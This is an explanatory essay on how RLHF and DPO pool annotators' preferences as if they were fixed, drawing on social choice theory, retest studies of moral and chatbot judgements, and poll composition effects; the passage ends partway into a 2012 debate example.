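# Learning collective preferences that change from hour to hour

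## How AI systems learn from human judgements, and what they assume about time

Preference learning fits a model to people's choices or ratings so that a system can predict what they prefer, or act on it. Companies that build chatbots depend on it because a language model, after its initial training, can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. One of the main ways to give it that tendency is to ask people which of its outputs they like better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their choices, rate highly. The people who compare or rate the outputs are called annotators, and are usually paid contractors.

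Developers pool the answers of many annotators, so a system learns a single collective preference. This preference changes over time because the same person answers differently on different days, news changes what people think, and some annotators leave while others join. The standard methods nevertheless treat every answer as a measurement of one quantity that stays constant while the answers are collected.

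### From one comparison to a reward model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their savings are safe in a small regional bank, and the chatbot produces two answers. Answer A is short and reassures the user that insurance covers deposits up to a limit, below which there is little to worry about. Answer B is longer, describes the ways a bank can fail and suggests splitting the money. An annotator reads both and picks A. The record of that choice contains the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

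A single choice gives almost no information about how much better A is. The usual way to get from many choices to a measure of quality is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns each option a score and derives the probability of a choice from the difference between two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo rating in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

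A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and produces such a score. Developers train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by lowering a penalty, called the loss, summed over all comparisons. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B.

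The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A second term in the objective penalises the language model for departing far from its original behaviour, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what annotators saw.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on Atari games and simulated robots, showing people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, for some 33,000 prompts. People preferred the outputs of the resulting model,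 a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is laborious and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the RLHF objective (high reward, minus a penalty for drifting) has a known best solution. For any question, the ideal trained model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward / β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how heavily drifting counts. Solved for the reward, the same equation reads:

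reward of an answer = β × log(trained probability / starting probability) + a constant

The constant is a sum over every possible answer to the question, so computing it takes a great deal of computation. But the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both answers to a question share the same constant, so it cancels. The resulting loss depends only on probabilities the language model already produces. For example, if β = 0.5 and training has quadrupled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log 8, about 1.04, and the implied chance of the annotator's choice is 74%. Developers adjust the language model directly until the recorded choices are probable under this formula.

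DPO is much simpler to engineer than RLHF, but it models the annotator in the same way, as a person whose choices follow fixed scores with some randomness.

### Where time disappears

Both losses add up one term per comparison. Every comparison counts equally, and no term contains a date. Rafailov and colleagues write of "a static dataset of comparisons", which is exact because reordering the records would not change the total.

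Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B to the savings question, 50 in the morning and 50 in the evening, and a regional bank fails at midday. Forty of the morning annotators choose A, the reassuring answer, but only 10 of the evening annotators do. A wins half of the day's comparisons, so the best Bradley-Terry fit is a score difference of zero, although the best fit would be about +1.4 for the morning alone and about −1.4 for the evening alone. If 100 indifferent annotators had split evenly all day, they would have produced the same loss and the same model, so the loss can't distinguish a change of mind from indifference or labelling errors.

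The outcome also depends on when annotators work. If 900 of 1,000 comparisons had come in before noon, the same two opinions would have produced a 74% preference for A. Each hour counts in proportion to the number of labels annotators happened to produce in it, which is a strange weighting that I doubt anyone chose deliberately.

Outdated labels can even influence training more than recent ones. Rafailov and colleagues show that in DPO, a comparison has a stronger effect on the model the more wrongly the model currently orders the pair. This helps correct the model's mistakes when the labels are accurate, but if people have since changed their minds, it trains the model back towards opinions they no longer hold.

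*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) spells out the assumption behind this approach, which is that for a given question there is one stable probability that people prefer one answer to another, and disagreement is noise around it. The paper focuses on annotators who work under prolonged strain, and offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements yet. Its statistical point applies more widely. If judgements depend on the state people are in, a reward model learns the average over the mix of states in the data. Collecting more labels averages out shifts that are independent between people and over time and centred on a stable preference, but it does not remove shifts that persist in one direction.

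Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, that in DPO and related methods changes in preference over time "appear as label noise". They call these changes preference drift and propose a version of DPO that gives older comparisons less weight. By contrast, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. This advice is sound if annotators have drifted from their instructions. But if their answers changed because they learned that a bank had failed, recalibrating them to match their morning answers would discard that new information.

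The assumption does more harm in some tasks than in others. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give three conditions under which pooling answers recovers a real signal: annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, they hold views that persist across time and context, and the interface captures those views without distortion. They think many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially where one answer is clearly better. Judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support are much less likely to meet them, and are also the most likely to be affected by events.

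Early RLHF did discard old data in one case, when Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for Atari games on only the most recent 3,000 labels. They did this because the game-playing agent reached new situations as it improved, and only the newest labels covered them. They were not accounting for changes in people. They handled human inconsistency separately, by assuming a constant 10% chance that a person answers at random.

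### One model, many people

Pooling judgements hides both changes over time and disagreement between people. The theory of how to combine conflicting judgements, called social choice theory, is much older than the theory of how they change. Christian List's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes or judgements, into collective outputs. An aggregation rule is any procedure that does this, such as majority voting or averaging scores.

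Even a rule that looks harmless, such as majority voting, can fail to pick a best answer. Suppose the savings example had a third answer, C, that simply refers the user to a financial adviser, and three annotators ranked the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each answer loses to another by majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

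In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that one might want a rule to meet:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- There is no one person whose strict preferences the group always shares.
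- The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives. One way around this is to have people grade the alternatives instead of ranking them. Another is to assume that some combinations of rankings never occur, where that assumption is safe.

Arrow's framework holds the people and the alternatives fixed and does not represent time. A rule must work for every set of rankings these people might have, and the encyclopedia entry describes these sets as different possible worlds. If we instead read them as the rankings people hold at successive hours, the last condition on the list limits how the group's ranking can change. If nobody's view of A against B changed between noon and six, the group's ranking of A against B may not change either, even if opinions of C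 did. Ian Little objected to this kind of requirement in 1952. He argued that when tastes change there is a new ordering, and no reason to require that it bear any particular relation to the old one.

A developer who trains one reward model on many people's choices has already adopted an aggregation rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) describes RLHF as a form of voting in which the loss function determines the voting rule. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the resulting ranking matches the Borda count, a points-based voting method (*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, 2026). For the three annotators above, the fit gives A, B and C identical scores. These scores show neither the circle nor the disagreement between people, just as the midday change of mind was lost.

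Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to RLHF. Annotators compare some of the answers instead of ranking them all, and a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats the classical impossibility results as suggestive for RLHF but not decisive.

The choice of voters matters as much as the rule for combining their votes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to a particular set of contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Those contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of answers had been equally hard to judge, that rate would correspond to splits of roughly 84 to 16. Because of cost, most comparisons had only one labeller, so one usually cannot tell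 from the data whether a given label reflects the majority or the minority view.

### Why a collective reading moves

In the savings example, support for answer A fell from 80% in the morning to 20% in the evening. The midday bank failure is the obvious explanation, but a collective reading can move between one hour and the next for four reasons:

- **Different people answered.** Nobody changed their mind, but the evening's annotators were more cautious people to begin with. This is a composition effect.
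- **The answers were noisy.** People were tired, careless or had no real view, and would have answered differently at another sitting without any news.
- **Opinion moved briefly.** The failure alarmed people, and within days most of them are back where they began.
- **Opinion moved for good.** People learned something about small banks and will go on judging by it.

Independent noise alone would almost never produce a fall of 60 points between two groups of 50, but it would produce a gap of at least ten points about one time in four when nothing has changed. Many datasets lack the records needed to tell the causes apart. Identifying a composition effect requires knowing who answered, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that RLHF datasets often include timestamps but less reliably include annotator identities. Measuring noise requires asking the same person the same question twice. A brief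 swing and a lasting one look identical in the records at six in the evening, so distinguishing them requires later answers.

Even when a change in someone's moral preference has been correctly diagnosed, designers must still decide whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average, or neither. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) raise this question in *Moral Change or Noise?*, for which they repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The latest answer should not automatically take priority. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and some time later asks it to order fast food. They compare combining one person's preferences across time to combining preferences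 across people, with the added difficulty that the system's own actions can change what people want.

A collective reading has both problems. A chatbot that adjusts within minutes would give evening users the caution that evening annotators favour, but it would also react to every brief alarm and every change of annotator shift. One that adjusts over months would be steady, but it would keep reassuring depositors for weeks after their bank had failed. Designers have to decide which of the four kinds of movement a system should respond to, and how fast.

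## Why the same person gives different answers

For sixty years, survey researchers have measured the noise in people's answers by asking the same question twice. AI developers rarely do this, and the most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated questions needed to measure it. When researchers have repeated questions after a few days, people have changed between about one in twenty and one in three of their answers. The rate depended largely on how hard the question was, and there was usually no relevant news in between.

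A person who picks answer A on Monday and B on Thursday may have no opinion, may have improvised one each time, may have misread the question, or may have changed their mind. A developer would want to discard the answers if the person has no opinion, average several answers if they were improvised, rewrite the question if people misread it, and at least consider following a real change of mind.

### Four things that can lie behind an inconsistent answer

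Some people answer without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the finding that people do this to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. On some issues, many respondents might as well have answered at random. Offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change a survey's results.

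Some people have relevant views but no finished answer, so they put one together when somebody asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. It would explain why people sometimes choose A over B and then rate B higher, or react differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate. The political scientist John Zaller suggested a possible mechanism, in which a person holds a mixture of considerations, some on each side, and answers from the ones that come to mind at the time.

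Suppose an annotator knows ten considerations that bear on the two chatbot answers about savings, seven favouring the reassuring answer A and three the cautious answer B. If one comes to mind at random and decides the choice, the annotator picks A 70% of the time, and two sittings give different answers 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If three come to mind and the majority decides, the annotator picks A 82% of the time, and two sittings differ 30% of the time. The annotator's views stay the same throughout, but the answer is steadier when more considerations come to mind at once. Many sittings together show a definite lean towards A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training a model on this kind of lean can be defensible.

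People may also give different answers because the question is ambiguous. "Helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical, so an annotator who reads it one way on Monday and another on Thursday will contradict themselves without any change in what they value. Asking twice can't reveal that an annotator always reads the word in the same unusual way, because their answers will be consistent.

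Finally, the person may have changed their mind after thinking again, talking to somebody or learning something. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences. None of these categories covers a change of mind, though a genuine preference that hasn't yet settled comes closest. Their formal model gives each annotator one preference per item and treats timing as a circumstance of the measurement, like wording. Someone who sincerely changed their mind between two ratings would therefore fail their test of consistency over time, and they take failing it as a sign of a non-attitude.

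Each explanation predicts something different if researchers keep asking:

| Behind the answers | What further questioning should show |
|---|---|
| No opinion | A nearly even split over many repeats, even on easy or trivial items; many switches to "I don't know" when the survey allows it |
| An opinion built on the spot | A lean to one side over many repeats; answers that follow the wording, the order or whatever the person was just thinking about |
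| A faulty question | People explain the question in different ways; obvious failures get good marks; rewording helps |
| A change of mind | One switch that lasts; related answers move with it; the person can often say what changed |

Two answers are too few to tell a change of mind from random choice, and even ten may not be enough if researchers ignore their order. The usual measure, response instability, ignores order because it is the share of occasions on which a person departs from their most common answer. Instability is 40% both for six As followed by four Bs, which suggest a change of mind, and for the same ten answers in jumbled order, which suggest random choice.

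### Who should get the kidney

The most detailed evidence comes from two kidney-allocation studies by overlapping teams at Duke and Carnegie Mellon. In the earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers ran the experiment twice, analysing answers from 19 people the first time and 52 the second. In the second run, each of the six pairs appeared twice per session.

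Three of the six pairs were easy, and people gave the same answer to them about 99% of the time. The other three were meant to divide people. In one of these, patient A would gain ten years of life, has one elderly dependant, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week after the operation and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependants, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. Participants chose A 53% of the time, and on average each participant made their own usual choice 86% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues report instability of 10–18% on controversial pairs in their abstract, but their results for the individual pairs range from 10% to 14%.

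Those percentages look small partly because of how the measure works. A person's usual answer is whichever one they gave more often, so someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would still give their usual answer about 59% of the time. Complete guessing therefore produces an instability of about 40%, not 50%. Two sittings also conflict more often than the percentages suggest. If everyone departed from their usual answer 14% of the time, any two sittings would disagree up to 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

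But people varied widely around these averages. On each of the three hard pairs in the second experiment, between 15 and 23 participants never changed their answer, while eight or nine gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time, as most people would if they answered by tossing a coin. Non-attitudes could explain the answers of that last group, but not those of the larger number of people who clearly leaned one way and sometimes chose the other.

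Carelessness doesn't explain those departures well either. In the second experiment, participants had to confirm each choice in a separate window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers. For the pair above, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they gave an unusual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual one. The number of differences between the patients didn't matter much, since one easy pair differed on all five characteristics, as the hard pairs did.

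The closeness of the choice did predict instability. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. On the hard pairs, participants chose more consistently when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This fits the idea that people construct their answers, because a small change in what comes to mind can change a close decision but not a clear one.

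Different answers are also consistent with indifference. Someone who thinks two patients are equally deserving may pick patient A one day and patient B the next. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this person's underlying strategy is stable even though the answers change.

### Unstable answers and unstable ways of deciding

If a person changes their answers only on close calls, a model of how they decide should look the same from one session to the next. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by training a separate model on each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people.

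Some of this disagreement comes from fitting a model to so few choices. When the researchers simulated participants who applied a fixed rule without error, models fitted to different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. So only the gap between 80% and 89% is evidence that people changed how they decided.

Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with up to five sessions about two days apart. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. If those who dropped out were less careful, the results understate instability. Each pair of patients differed on up to eight characteristics, including years of life gained, child dependants, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Participants again saw six pairs twice in every session. In the easiest pair, seven characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other;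 in the hardest, they were split four to four.

Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was higher on pairs with more trade-offs. With only six to ten repeats per person, guessing would produce instability of about 34–38%, so the highest average was more than half the rate expected from guessing. People whose choices depended on many characteristics were less consistent than people who looked at one or two.

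To measure changes in how people decide, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's 60 choices in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. They corrected for agreement that would arise by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two sessions' models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. Model stability can differ from answer stability. A participant who is indifferent between closely matched patients gives unstable answers but has a stable model. Another participant's model may change because they start to care more about dependants and less about waiting time, even though they give the same answers on the six repeated pairs.

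Model stability fell as the gap between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. (Keswani and colleagues call this correlation positive in their text, but the coefficient is negative and their figure caption describes a decline.) The trend is unlikely to be chance, but the length of the gap accounts for less than 2% of the variation in rank. Over a week or so, stability depends far more on who is answering than on the length of the gap.

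The researchers then split participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

| Repeated answers | Model of decisions | People | What changed across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a fairly simple way of deciding and relied increasingly on the characteristic they cared about most |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also simplified, but from a more complex start |
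| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many characteristics in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many characteristics and kept changing how much each one counted |

"Unstable" here means less stable than the median participant. A median split labels about half the participants unstable however consistent they all are, so the figure of 153 doesn't show how many people lack real preferences.

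Participants may have simplified because they were working out what they cared about, in which case their later choices are the better guide. Or they may have been tired and looked at one characteristic to get through the session. Keswani and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation fits an individual from choices alone, even over several sessions, because nobody recorded the reasons. They have similar difficulty telling whether the 153 people who were unstable on both measures treated each case afresh or answered partly at random. These people answered faster than the 55 whose decision models stayed steady.

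Keswani and colleagues trained a small Bradley-Terry neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices left out of the training. On average, the networks made 16 more mistakes per hundred choices for the 153 than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. A version of the language model GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers together, had a gap of only 5 mistakes per hundred between the same groups, but it made more mistakes than the individual networks in every group.

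No model can predict inconsistent answers perfectly. If a person chooses patient A on 80% of occasions, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong 20% of the time. But if the randomness were constant, a model would be as accurate next week as tomorrow. For the 153 people, errors rose with the number of questions since training when the researchers trained models on the first, third or fourth session, and the result for the second was borderline (p = 0.06). Either these people's priorities were drifting or they were becoming more erratic, and a developer would want to know which.

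### Looking for changes of mind

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) tested whether people judge the same moral dilemmas differently a week later. In each dilemma, killing one person would save five, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car. Participants rated six dilemmas on a seven-point scale, from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not", and rated them again about a week later. On average, 49% of the 288 participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Those who crossed moved an average of 3.6 points, so these weren't just small shifts around the middle.

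In a third round with 241 of the same people, those who had revised a judgement between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of revising it again. This suggests that many were moving back and forth rather than arriving at a new view. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness did not revise more often, though one would expect them to if most revisions came from reconsidering.

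The researchers also asked participants whether they had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas after thinking about or discussing them, and 16% said they had. These participants made only 16–19% of all the changes in ratings. Even that share may overstate the effect of reconsidering, since it counts all their changes, including any on dilemmas they had not reconsidered. But people are often poor judges of why they answer as they do, and some may have changed their minds without noticing.

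The correlation between successive rounds also rose, from 0.66 to 0.74. Some people may have been forming a view as they went along, or the less consistent participants may have dropped out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that reasoned changes of mind explain few of the changes they saw, but don't rule them out. Because they studied hypothetical dilemmas about railway cars in quiet weeks, we can't infer from their finding what share of answers would change for good reasons in the week of a bank failure, when a whole population has something new to think about.

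### Repeated ratings of chatbot answers

The little evidence available does not show that people are more consistent when they compare chatbot answers than when they judge moral dilemmas, even though moral dilemmas are harder than most of what annotators do. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study of whether people like chatbots to use stored personal information. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had themselves asked ChatGPT, and ten of them returned three days later to judge 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%).

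People repeated their preference in 74% of comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". This matches the finding on close kidney decisions, but with only 46 and 29 comparisons in the two groups, a difference that large could easily be chance. If all 75 comparisons were independent, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and the uncertainty is wider because they came from only ten people. In some of the 32% of comparisons where people didn't repeat their preference, they may have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides. Still, an instability of 20%, the top of the range for kidney decisions, would produce about 32% disagreement between two sittings.

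Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers in their own conversations, and PluriHarms contains 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful various requests would be, from 0 to 100. They propose four checks: show the same item again later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, and compare items that involve the same value. The datasets allowed only some of these. They counted a gap of at least 15 points between a person's two ratings as inconsistent, and found this in 20% of near-identical pairs in PRISM and 36% of similar pairs in PluriHarms. The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and was 55% in a much wider pool.

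Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given different scores to identical exchanges. One participant had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another had rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. They classed 57% of the cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences and 9% as measurement artifacts, such as a middling score for a chatbot that had only repeated the question. They classed the remaining case as a genuine but unsettled preference.

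These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because all 44 cases were already inconsistent. They also depend on the researchers' judgement about what a person could plausibly have an opinion on. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they saw no basis for a preference. They may be right, but PRISM participants rated answers within conversations, and the same cheerful greeting might be welcome at the start of one and irritating in the middle of another.

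The PluriHarms results are more useful for understanding collective readings because they show when individual inconsistency averages out. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except for wording. In one pair, a security researcher and a student of penetration testing each asked how to find weaknesses in an app. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points for 22% of annotators, but the averages were 48 and 49 because some people rated the first request higher, others rated the second higher, and the differences cancelled out.

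Another pair was about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. A similar share of annotators, 24%, gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart, and one rated them 100 and 0. The averages also differed, at 80 and 65. The version that mentioned "ignoring alarms" evidently sounded worse than the one about "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Hiring more annotators would remove the inconsistency about the app but not the one about the reactor, because the wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction.

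Categories can themselves cause inconsistent answers, even from an expert. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) reports on one reader who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled the function of each, three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the boundaries agreed at 0.47 to 0.73 but the labels at only 0.17 to 0.29. The reader had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity wasn't the problem. Often the same label began one step earlier or later than before. This is a case study of one reader, but it suggests that someone can see much the same structure in a text each time and still be unsure which of two neighbouring labels fits.

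Long annotation projects add fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the mood of some 3,500 tweets in Setswana over several weeks. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three had labelled within a minute and 0.65 on those labelled more than a day apart. The time between labels may not explain this difference, because the widely spaced labels came mostly from the later batches, near the end of term. The students might also have been working side by side when they labelled tweets within the same minute. The study also compares different people, rather than the same person at different times.

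### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Dropping annotators who contradict themselves can change the collective verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms by splitting annotators at the median of an inconsistency score, repeatedly drawing five at a time, and checking whether a majority of the five rated each request as harmful (above 50). Dropping the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. The abstract presents this gap between the halves as the shift that filtering causes, but dropping one half would move the overall average by about half as much.

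A change of this size shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. In the same exercise, keeping only the more consistent annotators reversed the verdicts on 17 requests, and keeping only the less consistent ones reversed them on 11. Some requests are so borderline that almost any change of annotators reverses the verdict.

Another problem is that the inconsistency score uses a person's ratings of different requests on one theme, such as self-harm, rather than repeated ratings of the same request. It compares the spread of those ratings with the spread of randomly chosen ratings by the same person. An annotator who rates everything about self-harm at 95 gets a low score. One who gives 95 to a request for methods and 15 to a worried parent's question gets a high score, though that person may just be drawing a sensible distinction. This may partly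 explain why "consistent" annotators seem stricter, because rating a whole theme as harmful makes someone look both consistent and severe.

A real retest would avoid that problem but not the deeper one, that filtering also removes people who have changed their minds. Suppose the same 100 annotators compare the two savings answers before and after the bank failure. In the morning 80 choose the reassuring answer A, and by evening 60 of them have switched to B, so support for A falls from 80% to 20%. A filter that keeps only people who gave the same answer twice would leave 40 annotators, 20 for A and 20 for B. Support for A would then be 50% both times, which is wrong for the morning and for the evening. The filter would hide the effect of any other event in the same way, because it removes everyone whose answer changed.

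Filtering also favours people who decide by simple rules. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more dependants will pass every consistency test, while someone who weighs eight characteristics will sometimes change their answer on close cases. Keswani and colleagues found that people with more complex ways of deciding were less consistent. If the developer removed them, the resulting composition effect would shift the collective preference towards people who decide by a single characteristic.

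Dropping difficult questions instead of people has its own drawback. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* evaluated its reward model only on 291 comparisons in which people had called one answer much better, because agreement on slight preferences was low. The model predicted 72.8% of them, about as well as people's own answers from three days earlier did. This is a reasonable way to get a clean test, but it leaves open how the model behaves on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues note that close calls are the most informative about where a person draws the line.

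Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate several objections to their wider argument. One is that annotators are inconsistent only because they aren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. The slower responses in the first kidney study support this reply. Another objection is that errors average out over enough annotators. They reply that errors in the same direction don't average out, and the reactor example supports this better than the inconsistency score does.

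A more technical objection is that a richer statistical model could account for the noise, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a constructed preference contains some information, unlike a non-attitude, so one noise term can't represent both properly. This is right in principle, but it helps only if developers can tell the two apart, and the researchers admit that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical ratings.

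They are more cautious about filtering than their headline result suggests. They warn that it may discard valid signal, recommend it mainly where the problem lies with identifiable annotators or items, and say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model. Their own data give little reason to expect that particular annotators are the problem, because inconsistency scores varied smoothly across annotators, with no separate cluster of bad ones. Demographic and psychological traits also hardly predicted the scores.

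Measuring one annotator's consistency is also difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. If a developer dismissed everyone who repeated fewer than 70% of their answers on 20 items, about one in eleven annotators whose true rate is 80% would be dismissed by chance. Giving inconsistent annotators less weight would do less damage than dismissing them, but it would still discount people's answers just when they were changing their minds.

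Repeated questions are still worth paying for. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Developers would learn most by repeating some items within an hour and others after several days. If people contradict themselves 15% of the time within the hour and 25% of the time after a week, the 15% is a rough measure of noise, and the week added the other ten points. Some of the kidney experiments repeated pairs both within and across sessions, but their instability figures combine the two.

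## How far news moves public opinion, and for how long

Polls often move by several points in the days after a major event, and much of that movement can come from a change in who answers them. This change accounted for more than half of the apparent movement after the US presidential debate of October 2012. Commentators usually attribute such movement to people changing their minds. News does change opinions, but most of the effects that researchers have traced to a single advertisement or article shrank within weeks. Each person's answers also vary at random, but this mostly averages out in large samples.

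### Who answered, and what they think

Suppose 90% of one group of annotators and 10% of another support a rule that chatbots should never comment on individual banks. On Monday each group supplies half of the answers, so measured support is 50%. On Tuesday the first group supplies 45% of the answers and the second 55%, so measured support falls to 46% (0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 10), though nobody has changed their mind.

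The average is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the answers times its level of support. Any change in the average between two dates therefore splits exactly into two parts:

change in average = sum of (change in share × mean support) + sum of (mean share × change in support)

"Mean" here is the midpoint between the values on the two dates. The first sum is the composition effect and the second is the effect of changed opinions. In the example, the first sum is −5% × 90 + 5% × 10, which is −4 points, and the second is zero.

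With two groups, the composition effect is the shift in their shares times the gap between their opinions, so a shift of 5 percentage points and a gap of 80 points produce a 4-point effect. Changes in the mix therefore barely affect the overall result on questions where the groups agree, but even a small change can move it a lot where they disagree sharply.

The formula also limits how much composition can explain. In the savings example, support for the reassuring answer fell from 80% to 20%. If two groups supported that answer at 90% and 10% throughout, the first group's share of the answers would have to fall from 87.5% to 12.5%. That could happen if a platform replaced one team of contractors with another at midday, but ordinary turnover is very unlikely to cause such a large change.

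The result depends on how an analyst groups people. If the analyst groups them by age when the real divide is political, a change in the political mix of respondents will look like a change of opinion. Pollsters made this mistake in 2012.

### The debate that seemed to move the polls

In mid-September 2012, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about four points. Obama was widely thought to have performed badly in the first televised debate, on October 3, and Romney led in nine of the twelve polls taken over the following week.

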